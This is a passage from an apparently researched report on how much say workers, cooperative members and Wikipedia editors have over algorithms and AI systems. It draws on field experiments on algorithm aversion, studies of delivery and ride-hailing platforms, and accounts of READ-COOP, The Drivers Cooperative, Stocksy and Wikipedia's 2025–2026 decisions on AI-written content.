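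The most basic limit of asking people to compare two recipients is that it presupposes the charity should have an algorithm. Robertson and Salehi (2020) illustrate the problem in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* with school places in San Francisco. From 2011, families ranked the schools they wanted, and places were assigned by an algorithm designed to satisfy as many of these preferences as possible. The schools remained segregated, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

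Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would still have been segregated, because families' choices were segregated too. Parents without a car could not realistically choose a distant school. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but families could not ask for that because they could only rank the existing schools.

Robertson and Salehi are less critical of the food charity's method. They accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources. They suggest that school districts should let families influence the rules, as the charity did with its stakeholders. They also want public discussion, so that people can hear one another's needs before they vote.

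Participants had no say in whether the charity adopted an algorithm. The charity had decided that it wanted one, and for what purpose, before the project began. Participants controlled the algorithm's objective and influenced the data through the earlier interviews. They approved of leaving the final choice to a dispatcher, but the vote did not cover this, when to introduce the system, or what would make the charity switch it off. A volunteer who thought the charity should hire another dispatcher instead could say so in an interview, but she could not express that view through her model, which could only rank pantries.

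### Shift workers' preferences

An employer could use the same method to set the weights in a rostering program, such as the penalties for short rests and refused requests in the care home. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues interviewed 25 shift workers as the workers used an online tool to build what the researchers call well-being models. The workers ranked tasks they liked or disliked, compared pairs of schedules and pairs of colleagues who might get a shift, and then checked what the tool had learned. They could first choose which factors mattered to them, which gave them a little more control than the food charity's participants had.

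Workers' task preferences varied widely, so a program that gave everyone the same weights would serve many of them badly. Comparing options in pairs helped workers discover what they wanted. Some found this empowering, because their employers did not consistently record or use their preferences. Some still wanted a person involved in scheduling.

The three managers in the study thought the tool could help them make schedules that workers liked better, but they disagreed about what a fair schedule was. In a workplace, this disagreement may matter more than the quality of the models. If two nurses want Christmas off, accurate models will show the conflict, but someone still has to decide who works. At the food charity, the Borda count and the weights resolved such conflicts. The shift-work study produced models of individual preferences but no schedule, so it can't show whether anyone slept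 better or was less likely to quit.

The term "well-being model" is also an overstatement, because the method captures what people prefer, which may not be good for them. A nurse might prefer six night shifts in a row because she needs the money, and the model would count this as good for her. The care home would still need limits on night work that apply regardless of anyone's preferences.

### Contributing a model instead of answers

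*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious form of participation for language models. Each participant contributes a small model trained on their own data and priorities, and software combines these models into one system. The software might send each question to the most suitable model, have several models criticise one another's answers, or merge the models themselves.

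The researchers contacted 236 academics and received 61 models. They tested 14 ways of combining up to 32 of these models on 15 tasks, including reasoning, factual knowledge and safety. The best combinations did up to 15% better than large models from single developers, some of which were bigger than all 32 contributed models together. The comparison was mainly with open models from around 2024. Systems that combined many models were also good at representing different cultures and values, and they solved more than 15% of the problems that every individual model had failed to solve.

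An organisation could use this approach to let each department or professional group maintain its own part of a shared assistant. Contributors would not be limited to the eight-factor list, because they could train a model on whatever they considered important. But training a model takes far more skill than choosing between two pantries, and few nurses or volunteers could do it without help. The contributors in the study were university laboratories, and the tests were benchmarks, not decisions at work. The researchers also kept only the 32 models that scored best, so a group with unusual priorities and a weak model might have been left out of the main system.

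The proposal's most useful idea for workplaces is that contributors could withdraw their models, which people who left the food charity's project early could not do with their contributions. Withdrawal is easy when the system sends each question to one model, because the rest still work after one is removed. But simple routing did not improve reliably as more models joined, and the three best methods all trained the contributed models further together. Removing one contributor's influence from a system trained this way would probably require retraining it.

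## A field experiment on workers' forecasts in a vending-machine company

Kohei Kawaguchi, an economist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), tested whether workers are more likely to follow an algorithm that includes their own forecasts, in a field experiment at a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Kawaguchi measured what workers did and what the machines sold, whereas the OECD's factory experiment recorded what participants thought of a simulated system. At 412 Food Rescue, dispatchers apparently never used the algorithm that included people's preferences.

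### Choosing drinks for a vending machine

A vending machine has few slots, and the only way to learn how well a new drink will sell at a particular spot is to try it there, which takes a slot from a drink that already sells. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, developed an algorithm to manage this trade-off. Each week of the season, it selects products for every machine in an area, then updates its estimates from that week's sales. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations, according to a research summary by HKUST (2023). In practice, workers had to change the drinks by hand, so its selections were only advice.

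The algorithm needs a starting value for each new drink, before there are any sales to learn from. In one version of the experiment, workers predicted how well new products would sell, and their predictions became the starting values. A simple formula for this kind of learning is

estimate = (k × starting value + n × average weekly sales) / (k + n)

where n is the number of weeks of sales data and k is how many weeks of data the starting value is worth. Suppose k is 2, a worker expects a new tea to sell 30 bottles a week, the standard starting value is 20, and the machine actually sells 22. After one week, the estimate is about 27 with the worker's forecast and about 21 without it. After eight weeks, the two estimates are 23.6 and 21.6. The forecast therefore matters most at the beginning, when it can decide whether a machine gets the tea at all. If a low forecast keeps the tea out, no sales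 data will ever correct the mistake.

Workers probably had something useful to contribute. Earlier, in *Essays in industrial economics*, Kawaguchi (2015) estimated that the people choosing products for a Tokyo vending-machine network raised expected revenue by 19.6% over a baseline. That gain is less impressive if the baseline was poor.

### Why workers ignored the advice

The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but on average they did not follow the algorithm, and revenue did not rise. They said they did not follow it mainly because of the extra work, according to HKUST (2022), an earlier summary of the experiment.

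Changing the drinks in a machine takes time, and an algorithm that aims only at revenue ignores that time. A worker with many machines to refill has good reason to skip a change that brings in little money, so skipping it need not reflect an irrational distrust of computers. The experiment collected workers' sales forecasts, but their complaint was about workload. Building a penalty for each product change into the algorithm might have persuaded more of them to follow it, much as a penalty for short rests would change the care home's roster.

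Including the forecasts made workers more willing to follow the advice, though HKUST describes the effect as slight. High performers were more likely than their colleagues to ignore the plain advice, but more likely to follow it once it took their forecasts into account. Including forecasts also worked better for experienced workers and for those to whom the company delegated more decisions. Being asked seems to have mattered most to people who were used to relying on their own judgement. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the experiment did not randomise workers' experience or independence.

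The accounts disagree about whether workers were more likely to follow the advice for machines with volatile sales or for those with steady sales. Kawaguchi reported in 2019 that volatile sales made workers more likely to follow it, but the 2023 summary reports the opposite.

Workers who adopted the algorithm avoided using it on the busiest machines, where a bad recommendation would have cost the most. This also limited the company's potential gains from good recommendations. The effects on sales were largely similar to the effects on which products workers stocked.

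Workers may have complied more often because someone asked for their opinion, or because their forecasts moved the recommendations closer to what they would have stocked anyway. One could separate these explanations by looking only at cases where the algorithm would have recommended the same drinks with or without the worker's forecast. If workers still complied more often in those cases when the algorithm used their forecasts, the reason would be that someone had asked them.

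### How little control is enough

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of having a say more cleanly, because the researchers control exactly how much say people have. Earlier experiments had found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its results.

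Participants predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked, from 0 to 100, on a maths test, based on nine facts about each. They could rely on their own judgement or use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. More accurate forecasts earned them more money. The researchers randomly assigned how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it. The table shows the results of an experiment with 288 people in a university laboratory and another with 816 people online.

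| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 points each | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 points each | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 points each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

People used the model much more when they were allowed to change its forecasts, but how much they could change them made no significant difference. Those who could move a forecast by only 2 points moved it by 1.33 points on average, which is tiny compared with the model's typical error. The researchers did not test limits below 2 points or, apart from unlimited changes, above 10, so the size of the limit may still matter to people outside that range.

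A further experiment examined how 818 people responded after they had used the model and learned how well they did. Participants who had been allowed to adjust its forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to accept them unchanged, and about equally so whether they could change a forecast by up to 10 points or by any amount. Everyone then chose a method for another round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% now chose to use it without any right to change it, compared with 12% of those who had never had that right. Having a small say can therefore make people more willing to give it up, though part of the gap may arise because people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own and so never learned how inaccurate these would have been.

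Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 points had a similar effect whether the forecasts came from a person or a model. It raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%. These experiments are therefore mainly evidence about how people respond to advice. The model was a simple statistical formula, so its accuracy tells us nothing about what current AI can do.

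### A good tool and a bad one

Participants who could adjust the model made better forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. In the last round of the experiment with 818 people, forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 points for those who relied on their own judgement, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to 10 points, and 20.25 for those who could adjust it freely.

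A rough calculation shows how the benefit arises. It combines these errors with the shares from the online experiment, where 47% chose the fixed model and about 70% the adjustable one:

average error = share using the model × error with the model + share not using it × error without it

- fixed model: 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5
- adjustable model: 0.70 × 17.9 + 0.30 × 24.5 = 19.9

The right to make small changes reduces the average error by about 1.7 points, almost entirely because workers use the tool more. This right is easy to grant, so an organisation with a good tool has little reason to withhold it.

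Suppose instead that the model is worse than the people, off by 30 points, and that the adjustments are too small to help. If the same shares of people use each model as before, the average error rises from 27.1 points with the fixed model to about 28.4 with the adjustable one. Letting people adjust the model then makes the results worse, because it leads more of them to use a bad tool.

People may not notice that a tool is bad. In *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2021) had participants forecast share prices after seeing an algorithm's forecast, which they could change freely. On average, participants relied about as much on an algorithm that performed poorly as on one that performed well.

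Letting people correct estimates doesn't guarantee that they correct the right ones, either. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people in Switzerland the same task of predicting maths results. Participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and from another person, which were equally accurate. When they had to accept the estimates unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Being allowed to adjust the estimates raised this by 7 percentage points and made participants more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments reduced accuracy, and they were least likely to intervene when the recommendation was furthest from the truth.

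The participants had the same facts as the model and received no feedback during the task, so they had little to base a correction on. Discretion is worth more when people have information that the software lacks. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that compared case lists drawn up by managers with lists drawn up by an algorithm. Using the algorithm's lists instead of the managers' reduced the share of cases that analysts completed on time by 5 percentage points, while suggesting a completion date for a case raised that share by about 4 percentage points. An employer that treats every departure from an algorithm as aversion may suppress useful knowledge of this kind.

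Giving workers a small say can also win their consent while management gives up little. The management of the care home could let nurses move the start of any shift by 15 minutes and leave the penalties for short rests and refused requests at zero. The laboratory results suggest that nurses would be more willing to accept the roster, even though it would still disrupt their sleep. Management would not have lied to them, because they would know exactly what they could change. However, participants in the experiments were paid for accurate forecasts, which the model was also meant to produce. Nurses and management may want different things from a roster, and wider acceptance of the program would then mainly benefit management.

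### Later tests of the effect

A recent experiment reproduced the main finding with a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. When participants could not change its forecasts, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could change each forecast by up to 50 bikes.

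The researchers also showed half of the participants graphs of how each factor affected the forecast. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, and the difference was not significant. The sample was too small to detect a slight effect, and participants saw the graphs only once. Still, the result suggests that employers shouldn't expect to win staff over just by publishing how a system works. Disclosure may be more useful to a works council looking for faults in the system.

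Participants who could change the model's forecasts freely were off by 100 bikes on average, which was no better than the model alone. But 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of these had seen its forecasts. Some people can evidently improve on a tool when they see its suggestions first, and an organisation could look for them by checking whose corrections are right.

These experiments all concern control over a system's output. Participation in configuration is closer to what Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) call process control, a say in how developers build the tool. In their study, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, participants who could choose the training algorithm were more willing to rely on the tool, but being able to change the model's inputs did not have this effect. Combining process control with the right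 to adjust results did not increase use further.

This is odd if people value a say because it lets them improve the tool, since an ordinary user knows more about which facts matter than about training methods. It makes more sense if they simply like to have made a choice. The evidence is not entirely consistent, though. Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* only partly replicated earlier findings about control over results. A conference poster by Kilburn and Jackson (2025), *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that letting people customise a decision aid had no significant effect on how much they trusted it, but people may well use a tool they don't particularly trust if they can correct it.

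None of these experiments used generative AI. People who draft a letter with a chatbot can normally change every word, so permission to make small changes would add nothing. The findings are more relevant to systems whose decisions take effect directly, such as a program that publishes a roster or sends a courier to a restaurant.

### Delivery riders who choose their own orders

In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, Chan, Kyung and colleagues (2023) tested giving food-delivery riders a more substantial say. They ran a randomised field experiment with members of one of Asia's largest delivery riders' unions who worked for the leading delivery app in their market. In one group, the algorithm assigned orders and riders had no choice. A second group chose orders from a list that the AI recommended, and a third worked without AI.

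A summary by Kyung, also titled *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, reports that riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those who had to accept the algorithm's assignments, but made more profit. They also felt more skilled and more autonomous than riders in either of the other groups. Having a choice brought these riders a material benefit, which the right to move a forecast by 2 points could hardly provide.

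It is less clear that everyone gained. The study measured profit per distance travelled, which can rise while hourly earnings fall. If a rider makes 5% more on a trip of the same length but takes 10% longer, earnings per hour of delivery fall by about 5%. Customers also wait longer for their food. Chan and colleagues say only that the arrangement could benefit the platform. Union members may value autonomy more than other riders do.

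In *Unintended Consequences of Algorithmic Management*, Kim, Kang and colleagues followed drivers at a South Korean ride-hailing platform who joined or left a franchise scheme. In the scheme, software matched drivers with passengers, and drivers could no longer decide which rides to accept. They spent less time driving around empty and earned more under automatic matching. Both patterns persisted after drivers left the scheme, perhaps because they had learned better places to wait.

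This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment, because drivers who join a franchise may differ from those who don't, and membership may bring other advantages. But a platform that has data on all the requests in a city can plausibly match some rides better than a driver who sees only a few. The delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers also had a say, at most, over individual jobs. The software still selected the orders that appeared on a rider's list, and workers in neither study had any influence over how it selected them.

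## AI decisions by cooperative members and Wikipedia editors

Delivery riders who owned their app through a cooperative could in principle vote on how it compiles the list of orders they choose from. Wikipedia's volunteer editors don't own the encyclopedia, but they write it, and in 2025 their protests halted a test of AI-written summaries.

### One member, one vote

Cooperative members normally get no extra votes for investing more money, unlike shareholders in an investor-owned company, who normally have votes in proportion to their shares. Members vote mainly at general meetings, where they elect a board, approve the accounts and change the rules. The board appoints managers, who hire developers or buy software.

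Members delegate most technical choices. If nurses owned their care home as a cooperative, they could vote to have the rostering program avoid short rests between shifts more strongly. Somebody would still have to decide how much more strongly, check how many shifts this leaves unfilled, and call the vendor if the program doesn't offer the setting. A yearly members' meeting can't do that. It can replace a board that ignores the vote, but perhaps only after months of bad rosters.

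CoopCycle, a federation founded in 2017, provides dispatch software to bicycle-delivery cooperatives in several countries. Each member cooperative has one vote (Gualavisí and Vizuete-Sandoval, *Solidarity across borders*, 2026), so a cooperative with three riders has as much say over the shared software as one with thirty.

### READ-COOP keeps its models closed

READ-COOP owns Transkribus, a service that uses AI to transcribe historical handwriting. Universities developed it with €10.6 million in EU grants. When the funding ended in 2019, the project became a cooperative of archives, libraries, universities, companies and private researchers. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) describe its history in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*. Nearly all of them are board members, so this is largely the cooperative's own account, although the journal also printed a reviewer's critical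 report.

READ-COOP departs somewhat from one member, one vote. A private member gets one vote for a €250 share, while an institution gets one vote for €1,000 and up to five for €5,000. Large institutions therefore have more say than individuals, but none can buy control. The general meeting has the final say, and a board of two to five directors, including at least two employees, runs the business.

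One of the cooperative's most important AI policies is to keep its models closed. Customers can export their transcripts and training data, but not the text-recognition models they have trained on the platform. Terras and colleagues argue that large AI companies could otherwise copy the technology and destroy the cooperative's income. There is no sign that members voted on this policy, and some who answered a survey were unhappy with it.

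The reviewer, Thibault Clérice, points out that Teklia, an ordinary company in the same field, publishes its software and models. He also notes that READ-COOP's terms of service allowed customers to export their models until 2024, when that clause disappeared, apparently without notice to users. As far as he knows, the export function never existed. Clérice isn't neutral either, because he has worked on a competing open-source program. Still, the comparison with Teklia shows that member ownership doesn't necessarily make AI more open.

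Members had more influence over prices and features. In October 2020 READ-COOP began charging for transcription by volume, with some free credits, and it changed the pricing again in January 2024. Management collected members' feedback on the pricing and says it took it seriously, which amounts to consultation. Developers also test mock-ups of new features with members before programming them, much as the Nordic graphic workers tried out cardboard equipment.

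Member archives, including Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch national archive, also provided 18 million words to train a model for Dutch handwriting. The model gets about 4.9% of characters wrong on average. Public archives may be more willing to share data with a firm they partly own, though a company they didn't own could also have asked them for it.

The survey suggests that members value the cooperative form more for trust than for performance. Of the 34 who responded in 2023, 62% thought it made technology providers more transparent and 59% thought it made them more trustworthy, while 26% thought it made them more efficient and 21% more effective. This fits the consent claim better than the knowledge claim. But the respondents were few and unusually committed. More than two-thirds of those who answered a question about attending annual meetings had been to one.

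READ-COOP differs most clearly from an investor-owned rival in that it reinvests its earnings and has no outside shareholders to pay. It also can't sell itself to an investor if money runs out. Its staff costs had reached 85% of turnover before it cut jobs in early 2024. General-purpose AI models are now moving into its field, as Transkribus acknowledged in the programme for its 2026 user conference. Members may soon have to decide whether to keep paying for their own specialised model.

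### The Drivers Cooperative and its app

The Drivers Cooperative launched in New York in 2021 to compete with Uber and Lyft. Each driver owns one share and has one vote, according to WordDisk's *The Drivers Cooperative*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The cooperative fixes the fare when a passenger orders a car, and it rejects surge pricing, in which an algorithm raises fares when demand is high.

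The cooperative also stopped leaving decisions about expelling drivers to software. In Mozilla Foundation's *Move over Uber, these drivers are taking ownership of their industry*, co-founder Erik Forman contrasts a "secret algorithm" with the cooperative's board of elected drivers, who investigate a complaint and talk to the driver. He accepts that this costs more and takes more work. The change clearly reduces automation, but Forman gives no figures on how often the board's decisions differed from those software would have made.

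The app nearly ruined the cooperative. Tortorici (2026), in *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, gives an independent account based on 16 interviews and months of observation, mostly during the crisis. In 2022 the cooperative spent $600,000 developing the app, or about $3.60 for each of the 165,000 trips its drivers completed that year. An app costs about the same to develop however many trips it handles, so a company as large as Uber can spread the cost over many more trips.

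Forman led the development and often had to make urgent decisions while trying to run a democratic organisation. Many drivers didn't know about the technical problems until these affected their work. The app had bugs and couldn't handle shared rides. It also couldn't verify completed jobs, which let the firms that subcontracted rides withhold payment. By late 2023, according to a driver's message in an internal chat, engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month. That was about as much as the cooperative had left after paying drivers.

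Drivers and engineers had different interests, even though both belonged to the cooperative's wider community. A reasonably priced engineer in New York charges $150 to $200 an hour, while a driver earns roughly $20 to $40. Engineers wanted market rates, and drivers didn't want all the money spent on the app. The rules gave staff two seats on the board, and several drivers argued that drivers should hold most of the power.

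Forman left the board in October 2023. The New York cooperative then abandoned the app and stopped paying for the Google services the app depended on. By summer 2024, fewer than 50 drivers worked for the cooperative full-time and about as many part-time, on subcontracted public transport trips that they managed with another company's dispatch system. Meanwhile, Forman and the engineers fixed many of the app's bugs through a new company and offered the app to drivers in other American cities. The New York drivers had reconnected with the app by September 2025.

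Some drivers said their views had been included in the app's design, and some reported better earnings. But most members Tortorici interviewed saw the app's development as the turning point in the cooperative's decline. Taxi drivers can explain what they need from an app but may not be able to judge whether engineers can build it with the money available.

CoopCycle is a cheaper alternative because its members share one program. In Argentina, a federation of technology cooperatives chose to adapt CoopCycle's software instead of developing its own, and asked a public agency for funding. In *Empowering Riders, Redefining Delivery*, CoopCycle says its salaried developers follow a plan based on members' needs. It also says in *All of our mighty members* that members decide how much each contributes and how to spend the money.

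CoopCycle has few resources. Eurofound's undated profile *CoopCycle* reports two employees and about 30 volunteers for 70 cooperatives, which have 200 to 300 workers in total. CoopCycle's licence restricts the software to cooperatives and other organisations with limited profits, which stops large delivery companies from using it against the riders but also rules them out as paying customers.

### Stocksy's ban on AI images

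Stocksy, a Canadian cooperative that licenses photographs and videos, refuses AI-generated work and bans AI editing, such as using Photoshop's generative tools to remove a logo. It says this is because the US Copyright Office doesn't currently recognise work produced by generative AI as eligible for copyright. The ban also suits photographers who would otherwise compete with cheap generated pictures.

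Stocksy's members have a way to decide such questions. When Love wrote *Co-op Stands Out In Stock Photo Industry*, Stocksy had 1,900 members in 85 countries, divided into three classes: advisers, staff and artists. Any member can propose a resolution through an online process, which Shareable describes in *Platform consensus*. However, there is no known record of a member vote on the AI ban, so management may have introduced it without one.

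Investor-owned agencies' policies vary. Getty, like Stocksy, bans AI-generated submissions, including images made with Adobe's AI tools, according to PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* (2023). Adobe's own agency accepts them, according to Adobe's *Generative AI FAQ*. DepositPhotos refuses AI images from outside contributors but works with an AI image company, Bria.ai. Since Getty has much the same policy without being a cooperative, Stocksy's ban is weak evidence that member ownership changes decisions about AI.

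Ownership might matter more in decisions about training AI on existing photographs. Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, on contributors' work and paid them a bonus based on how many images or videos they had supplied and how often customers licensed them (Adobe, 2024). Adobe set that formula, whereas members of a cooperative could vote on the formula or on whether to allow training at all.

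### Wikipedia editors stop a test

The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, hosts Wikipedia and develops its software, while volunteers write the articles and make most of the rules about them. In June 2025 the Foundation began testing AI-generated summaries at the top of some articles. The idea dated back to Wikimedia's 2024 conference, according to *“Yuck”: Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt* (Whitwam, 2025).

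The test was to last two weeks, and only readers who opted in would see the summaries. The summaries came from Aya, a model by the Canadian company Cohere. A Foundation spokesperson told 404 Media that the purpose was to make complex articles more accessible to people with different reading levels. The Foundation also wanted to find out how volunteers might moderate such texts.

Editors reacted so badly that the Foundation paused the test within days. Their objections fall into two groups.

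The first objection concerned accuracy and its consequences for readers. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* predicted that the summaries would do immediate and irreversible harm to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. Others pointed to AI's tendency to make mistakes. Specialists could test these objections by comparing a few hundred summaries with the articles and counting the errors. The result would depend on the model, and models have improved greatly since June 2025.

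The second group of objections concerned the editors' own role. According to The Desk's *Wikipedia pauses test of AI-generated article summaries* (2025), editors feared that their contributions would be worth less if control passed to AI tools. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that some also complained that the Foundation had given them too little information in advance. Both complaints would stand even if the summaries were perfect. If most readers stop after an AI-generated summary, a volunteer who spent a week on the article has less reason to write another.

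Editors have a legitimate interest in their role, and readers share it to the extent that Wikipedia needs volunteers. But readers, who had no vote, may want a simpler version of an article they can't understand, such as one on quantum mechanics, regardless of who writes it. The Foundation reported that a small number of people in an earlier trial had considerable trust in the summaries and reacted more positively than expected. This suggests that editors don't speak for everyone who uses the site, though it doesn't prove that the summaries were correct.

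The protest clearly changed the configuration, since the Foundation stopped a system it had started to introduce. Nobody knows whether this made readers better off. The Foundation planned to have people check every summary and said it would return to the subject, so the pause was not a final rejection.

### The rule on AI-written articles

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors prohibited using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. Their earlier rule had covered only new articles written from scratch, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

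Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and adopt some after checking them, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use models to translate articles from other language editions, subject to separate guidance. As of early December 2026, no replacement for the rule is known.

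The official justification is mostly about accuracy. Text from language models often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, and even when asked only for light corrections, a model can change a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. Alex Lum, an Australian who has edited Wikipedia for more than 20 years, said in Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* that Google, voice assistants and chatbots all rely on Wikipedia's text. An error in an article could therefore spread to people who never visit the site.

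Workload was another reason. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that more and more administrative cases involved language models and that editors were overwhelmed. Someone can generate a plausible article in a minute, but a volunteer may need an hour to check its references. Even if only one article in ten contains a serious error, volunteers have to check all ten to find it.

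The editors' experience also shaped the details. Earlier proposals had failed because people agreed that something had to change but found the drafts too vague or too rigid, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). The final version warns against rejecting a text just because it sounds like AI, since some people write that way. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors should judge whether the text follows the content policies and look at the author's recent changes. The knowledge claim predicts this kind of improvement, because people who handle these cases know how easily they could accuse someone wrongly. No published figures show whether articles have become more accurate since March.

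### Owning a system and being hard to replace

New York's drivers lost their app for a time even though they owned their cooperative. Formal control let them elect a board and cut off funding, but they couldn't run the app because the engineers had kept control of the code and only the engineers knew how to fix the app. Wikipedia's editors stopped a project they disliked, although they own no part of the site.

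Wikipedia's editors are in a position more like the engineers'. The Foundation can't easily replace thousands of unpaid people who know the subjects and the rules. Editors also lose no wages if they leave, unlike the German couriers who were afraid to criticise their app. In the German robot plants, works councils mattered most for workers who were easy to replace, so people who are very hard to replace may need such formal rights less.

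This explanation is partly inference, since there is no evidence that editors organised a strike. The Foundation may have paused the test because the criticism convinced it, or because it depends on the editors' goodwill for many other projects. Either way, editors' ability to withdraw their labour is more useful for stopping a system such as the summary tool than for getting the Foundation to build a better one. Cooperative members, by contrast, can vote to spend any available money on what they want.

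Customers can also leave, but READ-COOP's closed models make this harder. An archive that has trained a model on its own manuscripts can take its transcripts with it, but would have to train another model elsewhere. Small customers without a vote have little formal control and may find it difficult to leave.

### Who turns up to vote

READ-COOP's attendance records show how participation can decline as an organisation grows. The figures include members represented by someone else.

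| Annual meeting | Members | Attending | Share of members | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 55 | 34 | 62% | 82% |
| 2021 | 87 | 49 | 56% | 69% |
| 2022 | 113 | 41 | 36% | 54% |
| 2023 | 147 | 58 | 39% | 51% |
| 2024 | 209 | 61 | 29% | 36% |
| 2025 | 255 | 75 | 29% | 41% |

In 2020, members with about 41% of all votes could pass a proposal that needed only a simple majority, if everyone present voted. By 2025, about 20% was enough, though the number of people attending had more than doubled. Terras and colleagues consider the turnout exceptionally good, and cite earlier research in which at least 95% of cooperative members took no part in governance.

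Growth may not be what lowers participation, since founders are probably keener than those who join later for a discount. Bunders (2023), in *Silicon law of oligarchy*, surveyed 418 members of four Italian platform cooperatives, which organise work through an app or website. Members who felt less attached to their cooperative and had fewer ties to other members were less likely to take part in decisions. The cooperative's size made no difference, though four cooperatives are too few for this to be conclusive.

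App-based work makes such ties harder to form. For *Platform cooperatives and the dilemmas of platform worker-member participation*, Mannan and Pek (2023) interviewed 21 leaders and founders and found that these cooperatives struggle with apathy and unequal participation. Their members often work for several platforms at once, rarely share a workplace and invest little money when they join. A driver who can switch to Uber has less reason to spend time discussing the cooperative's dispatch algorithm.

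Just over 40 Wikipedia editors, a tiny fraction of the total, took part in the discussion that produced the March 2026 rule. WrittenlyHub's *Why Wikipedia Can Reject AI and Still Stay Essential* puts the result at 44 to 2. The people who join such discussions may well be those who clean up the most bad text, which gives them useful knowledge and a fair claim to be heard. But editors who use AI without problems have little reason to draw attention to themselves, so the near-unanimous result may overstate agreement among editors.

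### Members against customers and newcomers

Giving members a vote can leave other affected people with less influence than they would have as customers of a company trying to keep their business. Passengers had only a consultative role in The Drivers Cooperative, while even the donors at 412 Food Rescue had 11 of the 100 votes. A driver's elected colleagues judge passengers' complaints. They probably have an understanding of the work that an algorithm lacks, but they may also be too lenient. Members don't always choose what pays them best, however, since fixed fares protect passengers from sudden price rises at the possible expense of drivers.

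Transkribus had 235,000 user accounts in October 2024 but only 227 members, some of them institutions with many users. Anyone can become a member by buying a share, but ordinary users have no access to the members' meetings, where pricing and new features are discussed. Members get discounts on transcription, so they have a reason to support higher list prices if the extra income pays for features they want.

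Stocksy, a cooperative, had limited itself to 1,000 artists, but clients wanted a wider range of pictures, according to Grassroots Economic Organizing's *Stocksy United removes its membership cap*. Existing members worried that new competitors would flood the agency and damage its reputation for quality. The Independent's *Stocksy United* reports that they voted to lift the limit, and that the board added a compromise letting members vote each year on whether to freeze admissions. Photographers waiting to join had no vote, much like the job applicants whom works councils may have disadvantaged in plants with robots. But Stocksy needed the photographers' pictures to keep its clients, which gave members a reason to let them in.

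Wikipedia's readers pay nothing and rarely take part in editors' discussions, so they have no vote and little bargaining power. The Foundation could still find out what would help them before it revives the AI summaries. It could show volunteer readers either the summary or the article's existing introduction, chosen at random, and test what they understood. Editors could check the same summaries for errors. Each group would then judge what it knows best, but editors would still have to decide whether to keep writing for a site that puts automatic text above their own.

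## How much participatory AI projects let people decide

Wikipedia's editors got the Wikimedia Foundation to halt a test of AI summaries within days. Reviews of dozens of AI projects suggest that few participants have that much power.

### What 80 research projects left open

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* reviews 80 papers by researchers who designed AI systems with some kind of participation. The reviewers recorded why each project involved people, who took part, how they took part and which decisions were open to them. They also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects.

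All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, for instance how the system explains its results. Only eight involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose. Eight, not necessarily the same ones, let them comment on the model, such as the data it uses or the objective it optimises. If the care home's rostering program had been typical of these projects, nurses could have influenced how the roster looks on their phones, but not how heavily the program penalises short rests.

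Participants could not rule out AI in any of the projects. This is partly because the reviewers included only papers that described the design of an AI system. A project whose participants had persuaded the organisers not to use AI would probably not have been in the sample. But the interviews also showed that people could often discuss only how an organisation would deploy AI, not whether it would.

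Participation was usually brief as well. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Only three of the 80 projects involved community members throughout. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 cases, and some used stand-ins, such as the actors who played patients in a project on a health counselling program.

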